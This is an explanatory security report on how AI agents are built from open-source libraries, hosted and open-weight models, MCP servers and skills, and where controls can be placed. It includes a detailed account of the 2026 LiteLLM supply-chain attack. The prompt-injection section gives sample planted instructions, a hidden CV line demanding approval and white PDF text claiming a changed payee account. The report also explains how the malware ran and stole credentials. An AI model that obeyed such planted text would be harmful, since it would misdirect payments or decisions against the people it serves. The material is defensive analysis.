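# How AI agents are built from open-source libraries and third-party models, and where security controls belong

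## The parts of an agent system and who supplies them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A chatbot only returns text, but the same model connected to a mailbox, a database and a payment service can read messages, look up records and move money. Developers rarely build such a system from scratch. They use an open-source library for the code around the model, rent or download the model from another company, and attach tools that third parties wrote.

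A weak component does harm in proportion to the files, networks and credentials it can reach, so each component's access matters as well as its supplier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in claiming that the weakest component sets the limit on the security of the whole system.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the developer's own computer. Other agents work in much the same way:

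1. A request enters. The agent software puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, for instance a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has proposed a call, the software runs it.
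4. The software appends the tool's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

The model only produces text, and ordinary code acts on that text. For this reason, *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate before anything executes. The prompt also grows as the agent works. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and Codex sends the history again with every query, so a sentence from an early tool result is still in the prompt many steps later unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space.

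### The layers and their suppliers

An agent's model is either hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the agent reaches it over an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The provider can update or replace what runs behind the API. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, and the developer's copy stays the same until somebody replaces it.

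Many agents reach their models through a model gateway, which is software or a service that passes requests to one of several models and usually holds the keys to them. Even without a gateway, the model's address may be a setting rather than part of the program, so anyone who can edit that setting can choose who receives every prompt. For example, Bolin explains that Codex CLI can send its prompts to any endpoint that implements the API it uses.

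The loop usually comes from an agent framework, an open-source library that supplies the memory, tool calling and coordination around a model. Developers download frameworks from public package registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A framework needs other packages (its dependencies), and those need further packages (transitive dependencies). *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 packages on PyPI, notes that a single package may depend on hundreds of others. The developer picks the framework by name, and the other packages are installed with it. To keep all this code the same after the build, the developer has to pin every package to an exact version, ideally with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents). Without pins, the next installation may fetch newer code.

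Tool servers are programs that offer an agent actions or data, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Architecture* (2026), part of the MCP specification dated 28 July 2026, allows a server to be a local process or a remote service. The application that embeds the model keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the context it needs, and enforces the security boundaries between servers.

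Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to change its list of tools while the agent runs and to notify connected applications. Bolin mentions this as a practical nuisance, because honouring a new list in the middle of a long conversation makes the next model query more expensive. Such changes also matter for security. *Why MCP security is different*, a practitioner's blog post, points out that the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description at any time, whereas a local server changes when the user installs an update. An update at least gives the user a chance to check what changed, although the practitioner's impression is that few people do.

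A skill is a downloadable folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular task. Developers and end users can browse third-party skills on public registries such as ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP (*MalSkills*, 2026). *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. The agent searches for one that fits the request, the framework copies the skill's text into the model's context, and the model then proposes actions that the framework carries out with the agent's tools. The agent may search an external repository at the time of the request, so it can end up with a skill that no developer saw at build time. *AgentFlow* (2026) notes that agents can also discover and install tools and MCP servers during execution. A skill may also depend on other skills, software packages and outside services, and *Skills Are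 Not Islands* (2026) sets out to map these dependencies.

The host machine sits underneath all this, and the organisation running the agent either owns it or rents it from a cloud provider. The machine holds the files, the network connections and the credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to access other systems).

### An invoice-processing agent

Suppose a company builds an agent to handle the invoices its suppliers email. An orchestration framework runs the agent's loop. A tool server on the company's machine fetches each email, and a small open-weight model extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details from the attachment. A retrieval library finds the matching purchase order in the company's document database. A hosted model, accessed through a gateway library, works out what to do next. A remote tool server run by the accounting vendor records the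 invoice and schedules the payment. The company has also downloaded a skill for resolving mismatches between invoices and orders. The skill includes a script that compares the two, and the framework has a built-in tool for running such scripts.

The agent uses four credentials. The key to the hosted model, the password to the document database and the token for the accounting system are in the memory of the agent's process. The mailbox token is in a settings file of the local tool server, a separate program that runs under the same user account.

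| Part | Supplier | Change after the build | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, retrieval library, gateway library | Open-source projects, through PyPI | None if the company pins versions; otherwise at the next installation | All four |
| Transitive packages | Many maintainers, most of them unknown to the company | The same, and pins must cover them too | All four |
| Hosted model | An AI company | Whenever the provider changes it | The model key, which comes with each request; can propose calls that use the mailbox and accounting tokens |
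| Small open-weight model | Whoever published the file | None until someone replaces the file | None as parameters; the code that loads it can reach all four |
| Mailbox server (local) | An open-source project | When the company installs an update | The mailbox token, and any file its user account can read |
| Accounting server (remote) | The accounting vendor | Whenever the vendor chooses | The accounting token |
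| Skill | An author on a public registry | When the agent or a user fetches a new copy | None as text; its script can read whatever the script tool allows |
| Host machine | The company or its cloud provider | When an administrator changes it | All four |

### Shared access within a process

The retrieval library can read the accounting token even though it doesn't need it. Operating systems grant permissions to a process, a running program with its own memory, rather than to the individual libraries inside it. When the framework, the gateway library and a date-formatting package four levels down the dependency tree run in one process, each can normally open the same files, use the same network connections and read the same secrets.

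When a Python program first imports a package, Python runs the package's initialisation code, which can trigger further imports. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* that this code can read files, contact the network and start other processes before the application calls any of the package's functions.

The same is true of JavaScript. Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, and its policy, Node.js' *Security*, states that code from the npm registry inherits all the privileges of the user who runs it. Node.js offers permissions for the process as a whole, but Node.js' *Permissions* likens them to a seat belt and warns that they do not protect against malicious code. Deno, another JavaScript runtime, lets developers withhold file or network access from a program, but it cannot give two modules on the same thread different levels of privilege.

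*GoLeash* (2025), a paper on enforcing runtime policies in Go, reviews several research systems that do separate libraries. One of them, MIR, analyses Node.js libraries and assigns each its own read, write and execute permissions. Another, Codejail, confines a Linux library with the help of a second process. A developer who installs an ordinary agent framework from PyPI gets no such separation by default.

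Moving a component into its own process helps only if the new process has less access than the old one. The invoice agent's mailbox server runs separately but under the same user account, so a rogue package in the agent's process can open the settings file and take the mailbox token. A sandbox around one tool also does not cover the others. Bolin writes that in Codex, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

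### Instructions and data in one prompt

The other way to attack an agent is through the text it reads. In prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in that text and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. Similarly, a supplier, or someone posing as one, can add a line of white text to a PDF telling the invoice agent that the payee's bank account has changed.

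The title's comparison is with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next. Prompts do carry labels. In Codex, each item has a role, and priority runs from system to developer to user to assistant. But the labels only indicate how much weight the model should give each item, and no mechanism enforces them.

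Developers can train models to favour instructions over data, or mark outside content as data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. The post also argues, from how present models work, that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but it doesn't prove this. Even if a complete fix is possible, designers should plan for an attacker who can directly use every tool the model can call, as long as the boundary between instructions and data is unreliable. For the invoice agent, that attacker could be anyone who knows the company's email address.

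Besides invoices, the model receives tool descriptions and skill instructions in its prompt. In some cases, the skill instructions are part of the system prompt. A supplier can therefore influence the agent without running any code in the agent's process. The MCP specification requires client software to treat a server's annotations, which are its own statements about how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

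### Malicious and flawed components

A malicious component is one that somebody built or altered to do harm. It may have been malicious from its first release, or an attacker may have broken into a legitimate project and published a malicious new version. A flawed component contains a mistake by its developers, which an attacker may later find and exploit.

The effects can look alike. Chen and Li studied only legitimate packages, and among the 20 published vulnerabilities in which initialisation triggered the fault, 14 let an attacker run arbitrary code. In one, a tool that generates Python files failed to check an input value, so an attacker could use it to insert a statement that ran when a program imported the generated file. The sample is small and leans towards serious faults, because those are the ones people publish security advisories about. Chen and Li also searched ordinary project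 histories and found 1,429 import bugs, 66.1% of which involved packages that import each other in a circle. Most of the bugs only kept the program from starting or running properly.

The distinction between a flawed package and a malicious one matters because the remedies can conflict. Updating quickly removes known flaws, but it can also bring in a poisoned release before anyone has noticed the poison. Holding versions back lowers that risk but leaves known flaws in place for longer. The distinction also affects who is responsible. Under the Node.js policy, harm that requires a malicious third-party package does not count as a vulnerability in Node.js, and whoever chose the package has to deal with it.

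Some attacks need neither kind of component. For example, the mailbox server is working as designed when it delivers an invoice with hidden instructions.

### Control points

A control point is a place in the supply chain or the running system where a security rule can be checked or enforced. The invoice agent has many control points. For example, a rule can be applied when a developer downloads a package, when the model file is loaded, when the framework receives a proposed tool call, when the host machine makes an outbound network connection, and when the accounting system accepts or refuses a token.

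Controls at these points either check a component before it runs or limit it while it runs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists typical defences for each stage of an application. For packaging and supply, these include file signatures, dependency scans, and software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a system's components and versions. For the tool-use stage, the survey lists least privilege (giving each component only the access its task requires), sandboxes, human approval, and logs of the agent's actions.

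A check can keep a bad package off the machine, but it covers the component only as it was when checked. A limit applies to whatever the component does, including things nobody foresaw, but it has to allow the actions the job requires, and a fraudulent payment can look much like a real one. The company can use both on some parts of the invoice agent, such as the framework, which it can scan before installation and confine afterwards. For the remote accounting server, the company can inspect little beyond the tool descriptions, which the vendor can change the next day. It therefore has to rely mainly on limits, such as a token that allows the agent to enter invoices but not pay them, and a person who approves each payment.

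## How developers combine frameworks and models

The invoice agent runs three libraries in one process and sends work to two models from different suppliers. Estimates of how typical this is depend on the source, and each source is incomplete. Public code shows which libraries developers combine, but seldom whether anyone relies on the result. Commercial products have real customers, but their code is mostly private. Usage records from gateway services show which models handle requests, but not the software built around them.

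### Agent projects on GitHub

Wang, Xu and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, for *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025). Each project's name or description had to contain the word "agent" together with "AI", "LLM" or "assistant". Each project also needed a non-empty README file, more than 10 stars (user bookmarks) and 5 forks (copies made by other developers), and a creation or update date between 2022 and July 2025. The researchers then kept the ten most frequent topic tags, which developers attach to their projects, that named an agent framework.

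| Framework | Main role | Stars | GitHub projects that depend on it | Projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Orchestration | 119,000 | 272,000 | 105 |
| LangGraph | Orchestration | 20,600 | 33,400 | 26 |
| AutoGen | Several agents working together | 51,400 | 3,900 | 22 |
| CrewAI | Several agents working together | 40,000 | 17,200 | 19 |
| LlamaIndex | Retrieval of data | 45,100 | 23,000 | 12 |
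| Swarm | Experiments | 20,600 | No data | 5 |
| BabyAGI | Experiments | 21,900 | No data | 3 |
| Camel | Several agents working together | 14,700 | 163 | 3 |
| Semantic Kernel | Orchestration | 26,600 | No data | 2 |
| MetaGPT | Several agents working together | 59,200 | 119 | 2 |

GitHub stars are a poor measure of how widely a framework is used. MetaGPT has more stars than any framework except LangChain, yet only 119 projects depend on it. The number of dependent projects matters more for security because it roughly indicates how far a poisoned release could spread.

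The list is also out of date. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of 15 leading open-source repositories as they stood in March 2026, includes four frameworks missing from the table: OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Hugging Face's smolagents. OpenAI and Google also supply models, so a developer can now get the framework and the model from the same company.

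Wang and colleagues describe two common pairings. The first combines an orchestration framework with a retrieval framework, typically LangChain with LlamaIndex. LangChain manages the steps of the task and LlamaIndex finds the relevant documents, which is roughly how the invoice agent works. The second combines a multi-agent framework with an orchestration framework, typically AutoGen with LangChain. AutoGen runs the conversation among the agents, and LangChain connects them to their models.

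The study's counts are inconsistent with its claim that 96% of the top-starred quarter of projects use two or more agent frameworks. A quarter of the 1,575 projects is about 394, and 96% of those is about 378. If each of these used at least two of the ten frameworks, the last column of the table would add up to at least 756. It adds up to only 199 for the whole sample, so at most 99 projects could use two or more of the ten.

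The figures may still be consistent. The 96% might cover only projects that declare a framework, or it might include frameworks outside the ten. The researchers also checked the dependency files of Python and JavaScript projects, and those files may list frameworks that the tags miss. But the paper doesn't state the denominator, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

The figure is decent evidence that developers of popular projects combine frameworks, but it can't show that nearly all agents contain two. Tags are also loose evidence, because the study assumes that frameworks tagged together are used together. A collection of tutorials might carry five framework tags without running any two of them in one program. Two frameworks may also come from the same supplier. LangChain and LangGraph, the top two in the table, share a GitHub organisation.

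### Version conflicts

The study has more detail on the problems developers face when they combine parts. The researchers used language models to summarise and sort 8,710 discussion threads from the projects. Version conflicts were a recurring complaint, making up roughly a quarter of the reported problems. A more precise figure isn't justified, because the paper variously gives the share as 23.53%, "over 23%" and "over 25%", and in one place treats it as a share of projects instead of reported problems.

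Many LangChain builds broke when Pydantic, a library that checks the format of data, moved from version 1 to version 2. CrewAI pinned exact versions of Pydantic and of LiteLLM, a gateway library, which often made it incompatible with other frameworks. AutoGen's developers redesigned it between versions 0.2 and 0.4, which broke older code. The community split, and several AutoGen packages ended up on PyPI.

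These problems are mainly nuisances, but they also affect security. Two frameworks in one Python environment normally have to share a single copy of each package. If one needs the old Pydantic and the other needs the new one, the developer can keep one framework on an older version or loosen a version pin, but either can weaken security. Running the frameworks in separate environments and processes takes more work, but it lets the developer give each process only the credentials it needs. With AutoGen, the developer also has to work out which of the packages to trust.

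The threads also include 399 pieces of feedback on MCP. One complaint was that the settings file for tool servers in Cline, a coding agent, synchronised to the cloud and wasn't a secure place to keep credentials. The invoice agent's mailbox token is stored in a similar file.

### Changing the model behind an agent

When developers pair AutoGen with LangChain, LangChain acts as a common model client, which is code that gives an agent one way to call many models. The agent passes the client a conversation, a list of tools and the name of a model. The client finds the model's provider, translates the request into the provider's format, adds the provider's key and sends the request. It then translates the reply into the form the agent expects. To change models, the developer edits the name in the settings. Wang and colleagues note that AutoGen's users can switch this way between models on OpenAI,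 Anthropic and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, without modifying AutoGen's core code.

Some agents change models in the middle of a task. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of coding agents, found ten that can route requests to more than one model and two that use a single model throughout. The usual motive is cost. One agent sends analysis and editing to an "advanced" model and routine steps, such as running tests, to a cheaper one. Cline lets the user configure one model for planning and another for acting. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can try a different model when an attempt fails. The ten include OpenHands, which has a router but uses a single model by default, so the count covers agents that support routing whether or not their users have turned it on.

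Changing the model can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent's code stays the same. The new model was trained differently, so it may resist prompt injection less well, or produce a proposed payment where the old one would have produced a question. Another company now receives the prompts, including any invoices and bank details in them, and any safeguards that the old provider ran on its own servers no longer apply. Earlier security tests are therefore weak evidence that the new combination is secure.

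Changing the host can change the service even when the model stays the same. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model over an API, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared such services in the last quarter of 2025. They varied materially in speed, context length (how much text the model can process at once), compatibility and error reporting. The study concludes that a measurement should name the provider, model, task and time, because the model's name alone doesn't identify the service.

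Small differences like these can make an agent fail. Suppose the invoice agent's code treats an empty reply as "no mismatch found". Under heavy load, the old host returned an error and the agent stopped. The new host returns an empty reply, so the agent schedules the payment. A shorter context length could cause a similar failure if the software drops the oldest text to make room and that text includes the payment rules. Developers should therefore run the same tests after changing the host as they would after changing the code.

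Switching between models is common, at least among people who use a service designed for it. OpenRouter, a gateway service, offers more than 400 models through one API. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analysed OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that the average account used more than five models, and that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. An account may belong to a company with many applications or to one person trying out new models, so these figures don't measure how many individual agents use several models.

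### Finished products

Commercial agents offer much less choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 products, selected from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. Each had to be publicly available, handle general-purpose tasks and work off the shelf for people without software engineering skills. It also had to have substantial public interest or a prominent or highly valued developer. Twelve are chat applications with tools, thirteen are enterprise platforms for automating business tasks, and five operate a browser, phone or computer.

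Most of the thirty products rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The paper says "nearly all" in places, but five of the products come from companies incorporated in China, and it also reports that Chinese developers run their own models. Nine products explicitly let the customer choose among model providers. Twenty support MCP, so many customers who can't change the model can still add tool servers.

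Twenty-three of the products are fully closed. The other seven publish the framework or the code around the model, as OpenAI does with Codex. Customers cannot independently find out which open-source packages the closed products contain or how old those packages are.

Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for only nine of 30 products, mainly developer tools and browser agents. The other 21 may also have one, but a buyer can't rely on a sandbox that the vendor hasn't described. The study can't settle whether they do, because the researchers worked from public information, ran no tests of their own, and received substantive comments from only four companies.

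Consumer products tend to come with guardrails, the built-in restrictions on what an agent may do, with eight of the thirty limiting what their tools can do and seven having defences against prompt injection. Platforms on which customers build their own agents mostly offer guardrails as optional modules. The documentation for seven of the thirteen enterprise products covers how to set up guardrails but includes no sandbox or other containment. For nine products, the researchers found no documented guardrails. A business that builds on one of these platforms may therefore start with less protection than someone using a consumer chatbot, unless it knows which modules to switch on.

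The Index also describes how control over an agent is divided. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, HubSpot supplies templates and connections to business data, OpenAI supplies the models, and the customer fills in the instructions and decides which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. The division is simpler in OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent, because one company controls both the model and the software around it, but as with all the products, the company has limited control over external tools.

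This makes agents hard to evaluate. An agent's behaviour depends on the tools it has and how freely it may act, so Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may be falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model. The project's website, AI Agent Index, reports that only four of the 13 products with the highest autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. It also concludes that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it concerns who controls each part, and a contract or a court can make one party responsible for a part it doesn't control.

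### Why the two pictures differ

The GitHub study suggests that developers build agents by combining open-source libraries and change models freely, while the Index suggests that agents are closed products that depend on three model families. Both can be accurate because the two studies used nearly opposite samples. Wang and colleagues could include only public code, and they counted projects with as few as 11 stars, some of which are probably demonstrations or coursework. The Index excludes development frameworks and anything that takes engineering skill to set up.

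The studies also differ in what they can observe. A closed product may well contain LangChain or other open-source packages, but the Index cannot detect them. GitHub developers often leave the choice of model to whoever runs the code, whereas vendors usually choose one before customers use the product. The GitHub data also end five months earlier.

Neither sample covers companies like the one in the invoice example, which builds an agent from public components and keeps it private. Such a company has the same kinds of dependencies as a GitHub project and uses live credentials like a commercial product, but has no vendor to set the guardrails. The samples don't show how many companies are in this position.

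### Which models do the work

OpenRouter's records are the best public view of model use across providers, and they show a large shift toward open-weight models within a year. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm a16z, found that open-weight models handled about a third of the service's tokens by late 2025. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis for the investment research firm Sacra, reports that Chinese open models alone have passed 50% since March 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the venture investor Tunguz, puts all open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to a named open or closed model. The last two figures measure different things and come from brief posts for investors, so the upward trend is more reliable than either percentage.

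Agents' share of the traffic grew even faster. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends by calling a tool. By that definition, agents accounted for 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026, and their monthly volume rose about 200-fold, from 1.8 trillion tokens to 371 trillion. Agents' share of requests is probably smaller than their share of tokens, because an agent resends its history at every step. In a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026, the average agent request used about 48,000 tokens, compared with roughly 9,500 for requests that involved neither agents nor coding.

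The two trends suggest that open-weight models now do a fair amount of agent work. That wasn't obvious in 2025, when Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about half of open-weight use and that Claude accounted for more than 60% of programming spending for most of the period they studied. In July 2026, however, 67.3% of all tokens were agentic. If Chinese open models handled half of all tokens that month, at least 17% of all tokens must have been agentic tokens handled by those models.

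OpenRouter is an unrepresentative sample, though. It handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and its users are disproportionately developers. Its data leaves out companies that have settled on Claude or GPT and buy directly from the provider, as well as companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Small models are the ones people most often run themselves, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. A large share of tokens can also correspond to a much smaller share of spending. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheaper tokens took over.

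In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers using a single model family used an open-weight one. Most of the recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of the Western families Llama and Mistral fell from 2025 to 2026. This sample is also skewed, because researchers have unusual reasons to want a model they can keep and rerun, and a published paper reflects choices that its authors made months earlier.

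Business surveys often come from firms with a stake in the results. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites one survey of executives by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and another by a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. The paper also uses card and bill payments from more than 70,000 US businesses, compiled by the payments company Ramp. Payment records don't depend on anyone's opinion, but a company that downloads a model for free makes no payment to the model's developer. Download counts would include that company, but they don't show how much the model is used. One download can serve millions of requests, while an automated build may fetch the same file every night only for tests.

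Safeguards at three large model providers would cover most of the products in the Index but miss much of OpenRouter's traffic. An agent built on a downloaded model may have no safeguards except those its developer adds.

### The arithmetic of many parts

Every framework brings further packages with it, and a simple calculation shows why the number matters. Let p be the chance that attackers compromise a given component within a year, and let n be the number of components. One component stays clean with probability 1 − p. If the components are independent of one another, all n stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that attackers compromise at least one is therefore

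1 − (1 − p)^n

For 200 packages and an assumed p of 0.1%, this gives 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

| Packages | p = 0.01% a year | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.6% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

The 0.1% is an illustration, and as the table shows, the result depends heavily on it. Real packages also differ in risk, since a library with one tired maintainer is an easier target than one with a security team. The formula is still useful for comparisons. If the company adds a second framework that brings in 80 new packages, the figure rises from 18% to 24%. If it instead removes 100 of the original 200, the figure drops to just under 10%.

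The invoice agent's packages share a process, so a single compromised package can read all four credentials. This is why the 18% figure is the chance that at least one package is compromised. The chance that the company loses its credentials is lower, because it would also have to install a poisoned version while that version is available. A careful company that pins its package versions may never do so.

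The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation because many packages share build tools, which test, scan and publish new releases. Anyone who controls such a tool may be able to tamper with every package that passes through it. In 2026, for example, a compromise of the security scanner Trivy led to poisoned releases of LiteLLM.

Shared tools can make compromises rarer but much more damaging. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one build tool serves all 200 packages, and compromising it is the only way to attack any of them. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, p is still 0.1% for each package. The chance that at least one package is compromised is also 0.1%, far below the 18% for independent compromises, but all 200 would be compromised at once. The average number of compromised packages is 0.2 a year in both cases.

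In practice, the packages have their own weaknesses, and the tool adds another. If p covers only the packages' own weaknesses and the tool has a 1% chance of compromise, the total risk rises from 18% to about 19%. The increase is small, but in one year out of a hundred, on average, every package may be bad at once. Replacing one library with a rival doesn't reduce this risk if the same tool builds both.

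Models can create the same kind of shared risk between companies. Two companies that share no packages may still depend on the same model family, so a problem with that family would affect both at once. Staufer and colleagues give price changes, outages and a decline in a model's safety as examples. They also see an advantage in this concentration, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models.

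## Compromised packages and flawed framework code

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the gateway library LiteLLM. Both versions stole credentials from the machines that ran them. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean. The attackers didn't need to change it because they had stolen the credentials LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. They got those credentials through Trivy, a tool developers use to find security problems in their software.

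### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The theft was one step in a longer campaign by a group called TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how the group used credentials stolen from one project to break into the next.

| March 2026 | Target | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy, made by Aqua Security | Published a malicious version, and moved 76 of the 77 version tags of the GitHub action that runs Trivy |
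| 20–22 | npm packages | Released a worm that used stolen npm tokens to republish packages with malware in them, including 44 from two publishers |
| 23 | Checkmarx, another security company | Compromised two GitHub actions and two code-editor extensions |
| 24 | LiteLLM | Published two malicious versions on PyPI |
| 27 | Telnyx, a telephony library | Published two malicious versions on PyPI |

The Trivy attack also got past a common form of pinning. A GitHub action is a ready-made step for an automated build, and developers often choose its version by a tag, which anyone who controls the project can move to different code. Builds that used one of the 76 tags the attackers moved ran the attackers' code even though the build settings hadn't changed. Pinning by hash would have prevented this.

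LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy at all. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives two further causes. Every step of LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes releases, ran in one shared environment on the CircleCI service. That environment also contained the credentials for publishing to PyPI and Docker registries, and those credentials stayed valid until someone replaced them. The poisoned scanner could therefore read them, even though a scanner never needs to publish anything. The invoice agent has the same weakness, since its retrieval library can read the accounting token.

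Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft in GitHub Actions, while LiteLLM's account places it in CircleCI. LiteLLM's account is more likely to be right because LiteLLM ran the pipeline. In both accounts, Trivy was unpinned.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) cites evidence suggesting that the attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. A developer who reviewed LiteLLM's code on GitHub that morning would have found nothing wrong. The same thing happened in June to pantheon-agents, a smaller agent package. Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h* reports that an attacker used a stolen PyPI token to upload two malicious versions, while the source code and its tags stayed clean. Reviewing source code therefore helps check a package only if someone has confirmed that the package was built from that code.

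### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The attackers released LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Datadog found that the two carried the same malware but triggered it differently. In 1.82.7, the malware was in one of the LiteLLM proxy server's files, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a ".pth" file, which made the malware run every time Python started.

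Python reads .pth files at startup. These files mainly list extra folders where Python should look for packages, but Python also executes some of their lines as code before it runs the user's program. A test script or an unrelated scheduled job in the same Python environment can therefore trigger the malware without importing LiteLLM, and its developer may not even know that LiteLLM is installed. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, passed this warning to a public security mailing list the same day.

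This complicates the clean-up. In its notice, LiteLLM suggested that users run "pip show litellm" to see which version they had. Pip is a Python program, so on a machine with 1.82.8 that check would normally have run the malware again. LiteLLM gave better advice after a second attack in October, when it told users to delete the malicious files before using pip.

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and anything in environment variables. It also installed a program that repeatedly checked the attackers' server for further instructions, and it tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove that program, and the attackers still had the stolen credentials, so Datadog advised users to assume that all credentials on any machine that had installed either version were exposed.

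A mistake in the attackers' .pth file led to the attack's discovery. The file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, and so on, until a machine at a company called FutureSearch ran out of memory and the staff traced the problem to LiteLLM. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC. Users then reported the attack on LiteLLM's GitHub page, but according to FutureSearch (2026), the owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned" and hundreds of bots spammed it. By then, the attackers probably controlled that account as well. After receiving 13 reports, PyPI blocked downloads by quarantining the project.

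### How long the malicious versions were available

Published figures for how long PyPI took to quarantine the compromised packages range from about 40 minutes to almost three hours. LiteLLM reported the lower figure. The higher one is the time between the first upload and the quarantine at 13:38 UTC in Integrity360's timeline.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. This figure is more reliable than the 40 minutes because PyPI received the uploads and imposed the quarantine. The 40-minute figure can't be right, since 40 minutes from the first upload would have ended at 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch found the malware. Willison (2026) reproduces part of FutureSearch investigator Callum McMahon's record, which shows that a fresh download from PyPI still delivered version 1.82.8.

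The download counts also support this. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions, there would be only 68,000 in 40 minutes.

LiteLLM told users to assume they were compromised if they had installed the package without pinning a version up to 16:00 UTC. That is later than every reported time for the quarantine, but the margin is sensible because companies often keep their own copies of packages, which may remain available after the original is quarantined.

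The malicious versions of Telnyx stayed available longer, for 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though the LiteLLM attack had put people on alert three days earlier.

### Why a model gateway is a rich target

Gateways are designed to hold keys, and one that serves a whole company can store a key for every provider in one database. An ordinary library may have access to just one or two model keys in the process where it runs. LiteLLM can run either as a library inside the agent's process or as a proxy, a separate server that many agents share.

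Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A company's domain can appear in data stolen from someone else, such as a contractor, so this isn't a count of companies that installed the malware. Another firm, CloudSEK, arrived at a similar figure of close to 2,500 exposed organisations.

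Many LiteLLM users never chose to install it. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools could have installed it as a transitive dependency. CrewAI pins LiteLLM to an exact version, which is inconvenient in other ways but keeps out new malicious releases. LiteLLM's own Docker image, which bundles the proxy with its dependencies, was safe in March because it also used pinned versions.

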